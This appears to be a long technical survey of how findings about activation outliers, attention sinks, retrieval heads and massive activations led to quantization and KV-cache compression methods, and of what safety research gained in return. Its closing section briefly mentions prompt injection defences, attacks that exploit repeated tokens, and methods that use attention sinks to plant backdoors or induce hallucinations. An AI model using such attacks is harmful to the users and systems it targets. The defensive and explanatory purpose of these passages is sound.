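A matrix multiplication consists of many sums, each combining one token's activations with one column of weights. Giving every token and every column its own scale improves on using one scale for the whole matrix. Dettmers and colleagues call this vector-wise quantization. It adds little computation because both scales are constant within a sum, so the chip can apply them after computing the sum. But outliers occur in the same few dimensions for most tokens, so most tokens still have at least one, and vector-wise quantization doesn't isolate them.

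A separate scale for each dimension would isolate them. Unfortunately, dimensions are what the sum runs over. Bondarenko and colleagues write the result as

s · Σⱼ sⱼ wⱼ qⱼ

where s is the scale for the weights, sⱼ the scale for dimension j, and wⱼ and qⱼ are the integers for its weight and activation. Because sⱼ differs from term to term, it cannot move outside the sum, and the chip would have to rescale numbers throughout the calculation. Fast 8-bit hardware doesn't support that. Bondarenko and colleagues compromised by giving groups of dimensions a shared scale.

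LLM.int8() splits the sum in two. If O is the set of dimensions that contain any value above 6, then

output ≈ Σ over j in O of xⱼwⱼ, in 16 bits + S · Σ over all other j of qⱼwⱼ, in 8 bits

where S combines the token's scale and the column's scale. In the earlier example, the 60 would go into the first sum, and the other five numbers would keep their step of 0.016. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, O had no more than 7 members, so the 16-bit part took up only about 0.1 percent more memory. Dettmers and colleagues measured these perplexities:

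| Method | 2.7 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, no quantization | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one scale per matrix | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, vector-wise | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With ordinary 8-bit rounding, the largest model predicts text worse than a model half its size. Keeping the outlier dimensions in 16 bits restores all of the lost prediction quality, which is very direct evidence of technical dependence. Keeping 7 random dimensions in 16 bits couldn't have the same effect, because the largest value would stay in the 8-bit part and the step size would not change.

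Zeropoint quantization recovered much of the loss without treating outliers separately. Absmax quantization reserves equal room for positive and negative values, while zeropoint quantization shifts the range to fit the data. The shift helps a lot because nearly all outlier dimensions have values of only one sign. At 13 billion parameters, vector-wise zeropoint quantization reached a perplexity of 13.47, compared with 16.48 for vector-wise absmax and 12.45 at full precision, so it recovered about three quarters of the loss. However, it can be slow on GPUs, and the remaining gap grew with model size.

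The method reduced the memory needed for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.96. It also let OPT-175B, a Meta model of similar size, run on a server with eight 24 GB consumer graphics cards, which could previously run OPT models only up to 66 billion parameters. This was mainly what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect, since people with less money could run the same model.

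LLM.int8() did not make models faster. On the same eight chips, BLOOM took 253 milliseconds per token with the method and 239 in 16 bits. Xiao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on OPT-13B, which took 237 milliseconds to process a batch of short texts, compared with 153 in 16 bits. The method is slower because hardware is inefficient at calculations split between 8 and 16 bits.

### Moving the scale into the weights

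Xiao and colleagues wanted 8-bit arithmetic throughout. Their method, SmoothQuant, divides the activations in each dimension j by a factor sⱼ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. Each product xⱼwⱼ stays the same, so the model's output does too, until rounding. The factor is

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

where Xⱼ stands for all the activations in dimension j and Wⱼ for the weights they meet. The exponent α sets how much of the difficulty moves into the weights, which are normally flat and easy to quantize. At α = 0.5, the largest activation and the largest weight in a dimension end up equal.

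Suppose an outlier dimension has activations up to 60 and weights up to 0.6. Then s is 10, and dividing the activations by s and multiplying the weights by s makes both maxima 6. In an ordinary dimension with maxima of 2 and 0.5, s is 2 and both maxima become 1. The ratio between the two dimensions' largest activations falls from 30 to 6, while the ratio between their largest weights rises from 1.2 to 6. Eight bits are enough to represent both the activations and the weights at that ratio. On OPT-175B, Xiao and colleagues got good results only with α between about 0.4 and 0.6.

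Engineers compute SmoothQuant's scaling factors once, from a few hundred sample sentences, and usually fold them into the preceding layer, so they add almost no computation when the model runs. OPT-175B's average accuracy on seven tasks was 66.9 percent in 16 bits, 35.5 percent with ordinary 8-bit rounding, and 66.8 percent with the fastest version of SmoothQuant. Models ran up to 1.56 times faster than in 16 bits and used about half the memory. A 530-billion-parameter model ran on 8 chips instead of 16 at similar speed, with the same average accuracy of 73.1 percent.

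SmoothQuant uses factors computed in advance, which can help only if the large values stay in the same dimensions from one text to the next. Xiao and colleagues cite Dettmers and colleagues for the existence of outliers, and confirm in their own plots that a dimension with an outlier has one for every token.

### Rotating the hidden state

SmoothQuant fails at four-bit precision, which allows only 16 values. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) report that it raises the perplexity of Meta's Llama-2-7B from 5.47 to 83.12. *DFRot* (2024) attributes this failure to the fact that scaling only moves outliers from activations to weights, and when the outliers are very large, no scaling balances the two well.

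Rotation spreads them over all dimensions. A rotation matrix Q satisfies QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix and Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying by Q and then by Qᵀ therefore changes nothing:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

An engineer can store QᵀW in place of W, where Q is a rotation matrix, and run the model on the rotated hidden state XQ. The normalization between layers in Llama models allows this because it divides each vector by its length (up to a constant), which rotation doesn't change. Normalization also multiplies each dimension by a learned number, so engineers first move these numbers into the neighbouring weights.

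Hadamard matrices work well as rotations because all their entries have the same magnitude and differ only in sign. The 4 × 4 version turns the vector 60, 1, −1, 2 into 31, 28, 30, 31. This roughly halves the largest value, and all four numbers now use the available range. In general, the rotation spreads an outlier across all d dimensions, adding or subtracting its value divided by √d in each. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, an outlier of 60 changes each dimension by less than 1.

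Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had already done this calculation for another purpose. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) wanted to know why the outliers that Dettmers had found line up with individual dimensions. They randomly rotated the hidden states of a 200-million-parameter model and measured kurtosis, a statistic for how often extreme values occur, which is 3 for a normal distribution. The kurtosis was far above 3 for the original hidden states and almost exactly 3 for the rotated ones.

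QuaRot, a method developed by Ashkboos and colleagues, uses rotation to spread outliers across dimensions, so that weights, activations and the KV cache can be stored in 4 bits without keeping any dimension at higher precision. Most of the rotations are merged into the weights, and the rest run as fast Hadamard transforms during inference. The perplexity of Llama-2-70B rose from 3.32 to 3.79, and the model kept 99 percent of its accuracy on six tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version lost more accuracy, falling about 4 points from 70. In tests on a single layer, prompt processing was up to 3.33 times faster, and text generation needed 3.89 times less memory. At 4 bits, spreading the outliers worked better than keeping them at higher precision. QUIK, an earlier 4-bit method from some of the same researchers, kept 256 outlier dimensions at higher precision and had a perplexity of 8.87 on the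 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 6.10 for QuaRot.

A month after QuaRot, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported in *SpinQuant* that the choice of rotation matters. They tried 100 random rotations on Llama-2-7B, and the best beat the worst by 13 points of accuracy. Random Hadamard matrices did better on average but still varied by 6 points. So they trained the rotation to minimise the quantized model's error, using 800 text samples and keeping the model's weights fixed. This gave Llama-2-7B an average accuracy of 64.0 percent with everything in 4 bits, against 66.9 percent in 16 bits and 39.0 percent for SmoothQuant. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, Llama-3-8B ran about three times faster on a laptop than in 16 bits.

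Liu and colleagues at Meta write that they were inspired by Elhage and colleagues' post and by SliceGPT, a method for removing dimensions from a model. They also cite the post for the idea that random rotation blends large and small values, and they use the same kurtosis test. The path from interpretability research to an efficiency method is unusually clear here, because the Anthropic team wasn't trying to compress anything and the engineers name their source.

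But the method would almost certainly have existed without the post. Ashkboos and colleagues don't cite it. They credit SliceGPT, which several of them had written, and QuIP, which rotates weight matrices to even out their entries. Another group had used Hadamard transforms for 4-bit training in 2023. SpinQuant mainly added training of the rotation to QuaRot, and Liu and colleagues did this because of the 13-point spread they had measured themselves. At most, the post probably helped one of these two similar methods appear slightly earlier.

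### Four-bit models in 2025 and 2026

Dettmers and colleagues had mixed results when they tried training in 8 bits. Quantizing the projections that produce queries, keys and values made a 1.1-billion-parameter model worse, and separating the outliers recovered only part of the lost performance. Three years later, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, a September 2025 report from Nvidia, described a 12-billion-parameter model trained mostly in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens. It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 62.62 percent for the same model trained in 8 bits. Its loss stayed within 1 percent of the 8-bit model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. Its coding scores were almost 3 points lower, which Nvidia suspects may be noise.

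The NVFP4 number format limits how many values an outlier can affect. It can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, and every 16 neighbouring numbers share a scale. An outlier of 60 sets its block's scale to 10, so any value in that block smaller than 2.5 in magnitude becomes zero. This affects only the outlier's 15 neighbours, whereas a single scale for each token, as in the earlier methods, would let it affect thousands of values. A further scale for the whole matrix keeps the block scales within range. Nvidia's Blackwell chips process this format directly, at two to three times the speed of 8-bit arithmetic.

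Even with small blocks, training diverged when the team put every linear layer into 4 bits, so they kept about 16 percent of these layers in 16 bits, most of them near the end of the model. They also applied random Hadamard transforms to spread outliers, but only in the calculation that updates the weights. Removing the transforms partway through training made the loss worse. In smaller tests, the transforms gave no measurable benefit in the forward pass, the calculation that produces the model's output.

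*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also uses Hadamard transforms only in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Quartet, a training recipe for the MXFP4 format, uses them in both passes because MXFP4 lacks NVFP4's extra scale for the whole matrix. An advantage of omitting them from the forward pass is that the trained model doesn't need them at inference.

4-bit methods still handle outliers explicitly, though they rarely need to locate them. LLM.int8() identified the particular dimensions that contained outliers, and SmoothQuant measured every dimension. Methods that use random rotations or small blocks treat all dimensions alike and rely only on a few activations being far larger than the rest. Learned rotations are a partial exception because they adapt to a particular model. They are mostly useful for compressing models already trained in 16 bits.

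### Who made the observation, and what interpretability got back

LLM.int8() doesn't meet the definition of a capabilities externality, because Dettmers and colleagues described the outliers and used them in the same paper, with compression as the purpose. They couldn't have published the method while withholding the finding, because the method makes no sense without it. They hoped to help researchers with little hardware, but acknowledged that companies with many chips could also serve more models.

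Tim Dettmers's second motive was an interest in how outliers change what transformers learn. In *llm int8 and emergent features* (2022), a blog post published alongside the paper, Dettmers describes trying out two pitches at a conference, one about making large models accessible and the other about outliers. Dettmers concluded that quantization research is like printers, which nobody cares about as long as they work, and devoted most of the post to outliers. In it, Dettmers suggests that transformers use outlier dimensions to cancel irrelevant features, but calls this idea speculative.

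*BERT Busters* better fits the pattern of analysis first and engineering later. Dettmers and colleagues cite it among several earlier studies of outliers, but they also cite Bondarenko and colleagues, who started from the engineering problem and published nearly a year before LLM.int8(). Knowing about outliers clearly helped. ZeroQuant, a 2022 method with finer scales but no special treatment of outliers, worked on a 20-billion-parameter model but fell to 35.8 percent accuracy on OPT-175B, close to chance. But a failure that bad would have sent engineers looking for the cause, and Bondarenko and colleagues had already shown how to find it, so a reasonable guess is that *BERT Busters* saved the field a few months at most.

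Interpretability research played only a small part in starting this exchange but gained more from it. Elhage and colleagues had believed individual dimensions of the residual stream should have no special meaning, because every component reads from it and writes to it through matrices that could absorb any rotation. The outliers showed that something in training breaks this symmetry. The team first removed the parts of the normalization step that treat dimensions separately, and the outliers remained. Next they rotated a finished model, and its loss hardly changed, which ruled out rounding in the forward pass as the cause. Finally they trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. When all layers shared one rotation, outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in but not in the residual stream. When each layer had its own rotation, the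 outliers almost vanished.

That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause of the special dimensions, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the existing dimensions as special. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on LessWrong, supports this. A 12-million-parameter language model trained with plain gradient descent, which makes no such adjustment, had no special dimensions. This finding is about how models form and is not a safety technique, but interpretability researchers can use it to judge when a single dimension might be worth studying.

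The models with rotated layers predicted text as well as the ordinary one, even though hardly any outliers formed when each layer had its own rotation. This result and BERT's recovery after fine-tuning suggest that models come to depend on outliers but don't need them from the start, and that developers could prevent outliers during training instead of working around them later.

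## Experiments on what a model must keep in memory: attention sinks and retrieval heads

Besides quantizing the KV cache, engineers can store fewer tokens in it if they know which ones a model doesn't need. Two findings from 2023 and 2024 showed much of what must be kept. Models need the first few tokens of a text, almost regardless of what those tokens are, and only some attention heads need the tokens in the middle.

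### Why a cache of recent tokens fails

The simplest way to limit the cache is a sliding window, which keeps the keys and values of the last thousand or so tokens and deletes older ones. Memory use and time per token then stay constant however long the text becomes. Guangxuan Xiao tried this as an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, while trying to make a model handle conversations longer than its training texts. Xiao reports in the MIT Han Lab blog post *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* that the model began to write nonsense as soon as the first tokens left the cache, although these were often just a start marker or a word like "the".

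The softmax formula explains why. In the earlier example with scores of 5, 0 and 0, the first token gets nearly all the attention. Removing it from the cache cuts the denominator from 150.4 to 2, so the remaining tokens get 50 percent each, 75 times as much as before. A head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream now adds the average of two irrelevant value vectors. If most heads in most layers rely on the first token in this way, their outputs all become wrong at the same time.

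Most attention heads in Llama-2-7B attend heavily to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) averaged the model's attention over 256 short sentences and found this pattern in every layer except the lowest two, where heads attended mainly to nearby tokens. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar figure for a medium-sized GPT-2, where the first token received 52 percent of all attention.

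Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first tokens matter for their meaning or only for their position. They had Llama-2-13B read a 65,000-token book with a cache of 1,024 tokens, and in one version they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks.

| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| First 4 tokens and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

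All three caches are the same size, so four tokens account for the whole difference. Using line breaks in place of the original words works almost as well, so the tokens' position matters far more than their meaning.

### Keeping the first four tokens

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens in the cache permanently and slides the window over the rest. It needs no further training. It also renumbers the cached tokens, because models handle distances between tokens badly when those distances exceed any in training. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 of a text, StreamingLLM numbers them 0 to 6, so no distance can exceed the size of the cache.

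Xiao and colleagues chose four after varying the number of first tokens while keeping the total cache size fixed. These are the perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books:

| First tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,360 | 460 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
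| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 12.12 |

Only Llama-2 benefits from keeping more than one of its first tokens. Pythia and Falcon get worse without their first tokens but don't collapse. Xiao and colleagues suspect that some models spread the sink over several tokens because their training texts had no consistent first token. A 160-million-parameter model that they trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text needed only that token, which supports this explanation.

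With StreamingLLM, perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens in all four model families. Llama-2-70B with StreamingLLM answered a long stream of easy science questions with 91.4 percent accuracy, compared with 91.3 percent when given each question separately and 0.1 percent with a plain sliding window.

StreamingLLM generated each token up to 22.2 times faster than the only alternative that gave acceptable text, which recomputes the keys and values of the whole window for every new token. The computation this takes grows with the square of the window's length. A plain sliding window needs about as much computation as StreamingLLM but doesn't give acceptable text, so StreamingLLM's main contribution was to make a fast method usable.

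StreamingLLM does not let a model recall text that has left the cache. Xiao and colleagues tested this by asking a version of Llama-2-7B about lines it had read earlier. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 75 percent when the answer lay 1,840 tokens back and zero when it lay 2,300 tokens back. With a cache of 16,384 tokens, accuracy was 28.5 percent at 13,800 tokens and zero at 18,400.

StreamingLLM scored 11.6 on questions about long stories, while cutting out the middle of each story scored 18.7. Xiao and colleagues recommend the method for everyday conversation and advise against using it for summaries or questions about long documents. A chatbot that has run for 4 million tokens should therefore still reply fluently, but it will no longer have access to nearly all of the earlier conversation.

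### Why sinks form

Engineers used attention sinks before anyone could explain them well. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 210 studies and finds that researchers began exploiting sinks in 2023, turned to explaining them in 2024, and began trying to get rid of them in 2025. Safety researchers worry about cases where an explanation comes first and engineers use it later, but here engineers needed only an observation.

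In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small models and changed one part of the setup at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if, on average, at least 30 percent of its attention went to the first token. By this measure, 99 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91 percent had one on random tokens. In their own models, sinks appeared after one or two thousand training steps. Fixing a particular token in the second or third position of every training text moved the sink there.

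One experiment changed the attention mechanism by giving each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. The model predicted text equally well with this key, but the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18 percent to zero, and 73 percent of heads had a sink on the extra key.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each attention weight separately, so the weights don't have to sum to one. Only 0.4 percent of heads then had a sink, and the loss fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, sinks returned in 30 percent of heads. This is good evidence that the sum-to-one constraint causes sinks, although Gu and colleagues conclude only that it is at least part of the cause.

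In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose that attention sinks are useful because they limit over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information from different tokens, and over many layers and long texts, the tokens' hidden states can become so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. A head that attends to a sink mixes in almost nothing. They describe a head in Gemma 7B, a Google model, that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, which has a very small value vector. They also found that changing one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", affected much more of the model's processing when they had removed the start marker.

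If sinks limit over-mixing, they should be stronger in models trained on longer texts and in larger models. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces had many. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a sink that receives at least 80 percent of the attention rose from 46 percent at 8 billion parameters to 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion.

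The two explanations are mostly compatible, and Xiangming Gu worked on both papers, but they differ on whether a model needs sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are necessary for effective learning from long texts, yet Gu's sigmoid models worked without them. A deep model probably just needs some way for a head to do nothing. A sigmoid head can do this by setting all its weights close to zero, but a softmax head needs a sink because its weights must sum to one.

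Gu's experiments cannot settle this, because over-mixing may have been mild in models with at most a billion parameters and a standard training text length of 2,048 tokens. At a billion parameters, the sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher than the softmax model's (3.10 compared with 3.07).

The papers also differ on whether larger models have more sinks. Gu and colleagues found that they did in only one of five model families. The threshold may explain part of the difference, because if 99 percent of the heads in an 8-billion-parameter model already meet the 30 percent threshold, a larger model can hardly have more.

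*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) fits this reconciliation. It argues that softmax models cannot avoid sinks on certain tasks that depend on a trigger, which resemble the job of the apostrophe head. Models may build their sinks in different ways, however. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), setting the learned constant in GPT-2's queries to zero drastically weakens the sink. Llama models have no such constant, so they must build their sinks differently.

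### The heads that look things up

StreamingLLM loses information from the middle of a text because it deletes those tokens for every head. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that only a few heads retrieve specific information from the middle. They had guessed, based on induction heads, that similar heads might copy an answer from anywhere in a long text.

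To find these heads, they hid a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only this sentence answers. A head copies a token if the model is writing a token from the needle while the head attends most strongly to that same token in the needle. Each head then gets a score:

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, varying the needle, its position and the length of the text, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

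Across the tested models, which came from four families, only 3 to 6 percent of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73 percent scored exactly zero. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so at these rates it would have about 30 to 60 retrieval heads. Fine-tuning a model for chat or for longer texts barely changed the pattern of scores.

Wu and colleagues then masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, and every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 percent. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. Models with masked retrieval heads still wrote fluently but made things up. When asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco, one suggested going to the beach, although the text recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park.

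Masking retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23 percent and damaged step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to keep referring back to the question. It hardly affected answers that a model gave directly from its own knowledge. The comparison with masking random heads makes the causal evidence stronger than an attention map alone could. But the score used to identify retrieval heads counts only literal copying, so it could miss heads that retrieve the meaning of a passage without repeating its words.

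When an unmasked model failed to find the needle and invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, which is the attention sink.

### A full cache for some heads

Wu and colleagues suggested using their finding to compress the KV cache. Six months later, two of them co-authored *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which does this by dividing heads into two groups. Retrieval heads keep the keys and values of every token. The others, called streaming heads, keep only those of the sinks and the most recent tokens, as in StreamingLLM.

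DuoAttention does not use Wu's score to sort the heads. It gives each set of keys and values a number α between 0 and 1 and mixes two versions of attention:

output = α · (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) · (attention to sinks and recent tokens)

Every α starts at 1. Training adjusts only the α values, not the model's weights, to keep the final hidden states close to the original ones when the model recalls ten random passkeys from a long text, and to make the α values as small as possible. An α stays high only if the model needs that head to attend to the middle of the text. Training takes 2,000 steps, or a few hours on eight chips. Afterwards, heads with an α above a threshold get a full cache and the rest get a short one.

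The formula for cache size shows what this saves. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of length 128, so in 16 bits its cache grows by

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token.

For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, a full cache for all 256 of this model's key-value heads takes 137 GB. DuoAttention gave half of the heads a full cache, which takes 69 GB. In its tests on long texts, the other 128 heads stored only the first 64 tokens and the most recent 256, which takes 21 MB across those heads.

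| Method | Cache after 1,048,576 tokens | Can the model recall the middle? |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 137 GB | Yes |
| DuoAttention, half the heads full | 69 GB | Yes |
| StreamingLLM, 2,048 tokens | 0.27 GB | No |

Total memory use for Llama-3-8B fell by less than half, at most 1.67 times in the measurements, because the model's weights take up the same space as before. Text generation was up to 1.50 times faster and prompt processing up to 1.63 times faster. The savings were larger for Llama-2-7B, where a quarter of the heads were enough. It used up to 2.55 times less memory, generated text up to 2.18 times faster and processed prompts up to 1.73 times faster.

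DuoAttention hardly reduced accuracy. With half its cache, Llama-3-70B scored 47.1 percent on a programming test, compared with 47.9 percent for the full model and 5.6 percent for StreamingLLM with the same amount of memory. Combined with 8-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, DuoAttention let Llama-3-8B process 3.3 million tokens on a single 80 GB chip, 6.4 times as many as the ordinary 16-bit model. This is what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect, and it comes from combining quantization with selective caching.

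It is less clear how much the discovery of retrieval heads contributed to DuoAttention. Xiao and colleagues cite that work for the distinction between heads, but when they sorted heads by attention patterns, as some rival methods do, the results were considerably worse than with trained α values. They also needed full caches for 25 to 50 percent of heads, far more than the 3 to 6 percent that Wu found to be retrieval heads. Part of the gap arises because four query heads in Llama-3-8B share each set of keys and values, so all four need a full cache if any one of them does. If 5 percent of heads were retrieval heads, scattered at random, about 19 percent of these groups would contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). The rest of the gap presumably comes from heads that use distant text without copying it word for word.

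FastGen, a 2023 method, already used each head's attention pattern to determine which tokens that head could discard, and RazorAttention separated retrieval heads from the rest in 2024. Selective caching would therefore probably have developed without Wu's paper, though perhaps a little later and with less knowledge of which heads to protect.

More recent work aims to improve models' answers as well as their efficiency. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the copying score to identify retrieval heads, then optimizes them to improve a model's performance on long texts. If this works well in large models, it would be a capability gain that depends directly on an interpretability finding.

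### Independent discoveries

*LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023), published in August, a month before StreamingLLM, also found that models need their first tokens. It proposed nearly the same cache: the first few tokens plus a recent window, with a limit on the distances between tokens. Keeping between 5 and 100 of the first tokens worked about equally well, but keeping none hurt performance substantially. The method preserved perplexity on texts of up to 200 million tokens. Generation was 2.7 times faster than with the original model, and memory use was 7.5 times lower.

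Han and colleagues arrived at the same remedy without describing the first token as a place for surplus attention. They plotted the hidden states of Llama-2 and found the first tokens in a region far from all the others. They reasoned that a sliding window removes a kind of value vector that the model always had in training. Chi Han was also an intern at Meta, so the two projects may have shared some influences, but Xiao and colleagues describe the work as concurrent.

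Barbero and colleagues trace the observation back to 2019, when researchers studying GPT-2 and BERT reported heads that attended to uninformative tokens and called this "null attention" or a "no-op". Nobody seems to have turned it into a cache method for the next four years, probably because few people needed a chatbot to run for days. Once they did, two groups found the method within weeks of each other, which strongly suggests that withholding the StreamingLLM paper would have delayed it very little.

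### Use in software and released models

Software developers adopted StreamingLLM within months. According to MIT's Han Lab, Intel added it in October 2023 to a library for running models on ordinary processors, Hugging Face added it to its widely used Transformers library in December, and Nvidia added it to TensorRT-LLM, its software for serving models, in January 2024. In August 2025, the lab still listed Hugging Face and TensorRT-LLM as users. These integrations are good evidence that engineers found the method useful, but they don't show how many deployed services use it.

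By 2025, developers were also building a form of sink into new models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models with the same kind of learned term in the softmax denominator that DeepSeek-V4 later used. According to Su and colleagues, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also has such a term.

The MIT post says that OpenAI explicitly attributes this design to StreamingLLM, but OpenAI's card only calls the term "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks" and cites a source for each. Evan Miller proposed off-by-one attention in 2023. It adds 1 to the softmax denominator, and Xiao and colleagues had cited it as a possible remedy. OpenAI might well have arrived at the same term from Miller's proposal alone.

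The sink term also contributes little to the small size of gpt-oss's cache. In the larger model, every other layer attends only to the last 128 tokens, so the cache keeps growing in only 18 of the 36 layers. It grows by 2 × 18 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 36,864 bytes per token, about a ninth of Llama-3-70B's rate. OpenAI credits this alternating pattern to GPT-3, which came before the research on sinks in caches.

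The term may still help the short-window layers, which can no longer attend to the first token after 128 tokens. But the model card doesn't compare the model with a version without the term, and Gu and colleagues found that models trained with small windows don't develop sinks. The term also doesn't fully replace ordinary sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that the smaller gpt-oss model still attends to its first token in the layers that have access to it.

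### What safety research gained

The clearest benefit so far is an explanation of why language models that have to repeat one word many times sometimes break off and write unrelated text, a known weakness that attackers can exploit. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the failure to attention sinks. A small set of neurons makes the first token a sink by giving it an unusually large hidden state. The same neurons respond to a long run of identical tokens, so the repeated words attract as much attention as a first token normally does. Identifying these neurons allowed the researchers to propose a patch for them. Gu and colleagues had already noticed that the usual sink disappears in Llama and Mistral models when every token is the same, and had proved that all the tokens then have identical hidden states.

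In gpt-oss, a later defence against prompt injection relies on the attention sink that OpenAI had added for general use. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document so that a model reading it will follow them. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds learned gates that can lower the attention scores between particular kinds of tokens, and finds that this makes models more robust to such attacks. Lowering every score by the same amount has no effect in an ordinary softmax, but with a sink term in the denominator, it moves attention from the text to the sink, so a head can ignore everything it is reading.

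Retrieval heads might also help detect invented answers, because they tend to attend to the sink when a model fails to find the relevant information. Wu and colleagues hoped their work would help reduce hallucination, but they tested an explanation of it and did not build a detector.

These gains are modest compared with the spread of StreamingLLM. Potts credits the study of attention sinks and outliers with numerous fundamental improvements to AI models, but he wrote in August 2025 that interpretability still had no success story in safety. Attackers have also learned from this research. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* cites one method that uses sinks to plant backdoors during unlearning (the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model) and another that uses them to make image-reading models hallucinate.

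## Massive activations and the architecture changes that followed

In many transformers, the hidden states of a few tokens contain one or two values thousands of times larger than the rest. These are mostly the same tokens that act as attention sinks, absorbing surplus attention. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these values and explained much of what they do. OpenAI, Xiaomi and Alibaba's Qwen team have all released models with attention altered so that the models need such values less or not at all. Unlike most cache and quantization methods, developers make these changes before training, and some improve a model's answers as well as its efficiency.

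### A handful of enormous numbers

Sun and colleagues roughly define a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When Llama-2-7B processes a short sentence, each layer has about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive. In one layer they measured, the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Llama-2-70B has values above 15,000.

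In Llama-2-7B, massive activations occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In Llama-2-13B only the first token has them, while in Mixtral-8x7B words such as "and" and "of" can have them too. A massive activation is a single number at a single token, whereas an outlier feature affects many tokens. Using Dettmers and colleagues' definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of them in a dimension with massive activations.

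To learn what massive activations do, researchers changed them in the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model normally.

| Massive activations in Llama-2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. The model needs its massive activations, but replacing them with their average values from other texts works just as well, so they carry no information it needs about the current text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as biases, constants that do not depend on the input.

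These constants affect attention through the normalization step before each attention block, which divides a vector by its root mean square. If a token has values of 2,000 and 1,000 in two of its 4,096 dimensions and 0.2 in all the others, its root mean square is about 35. Normalization turns the two large values into 57 and 29, and the others into 0.006. Without the two large values, the others would have become 1. Almost none of the token's meaning remains, so every token with massive activations enters attention as nearly the same vector. Its key is therefore nearly the same in every text, and heads can learn queries that match it.

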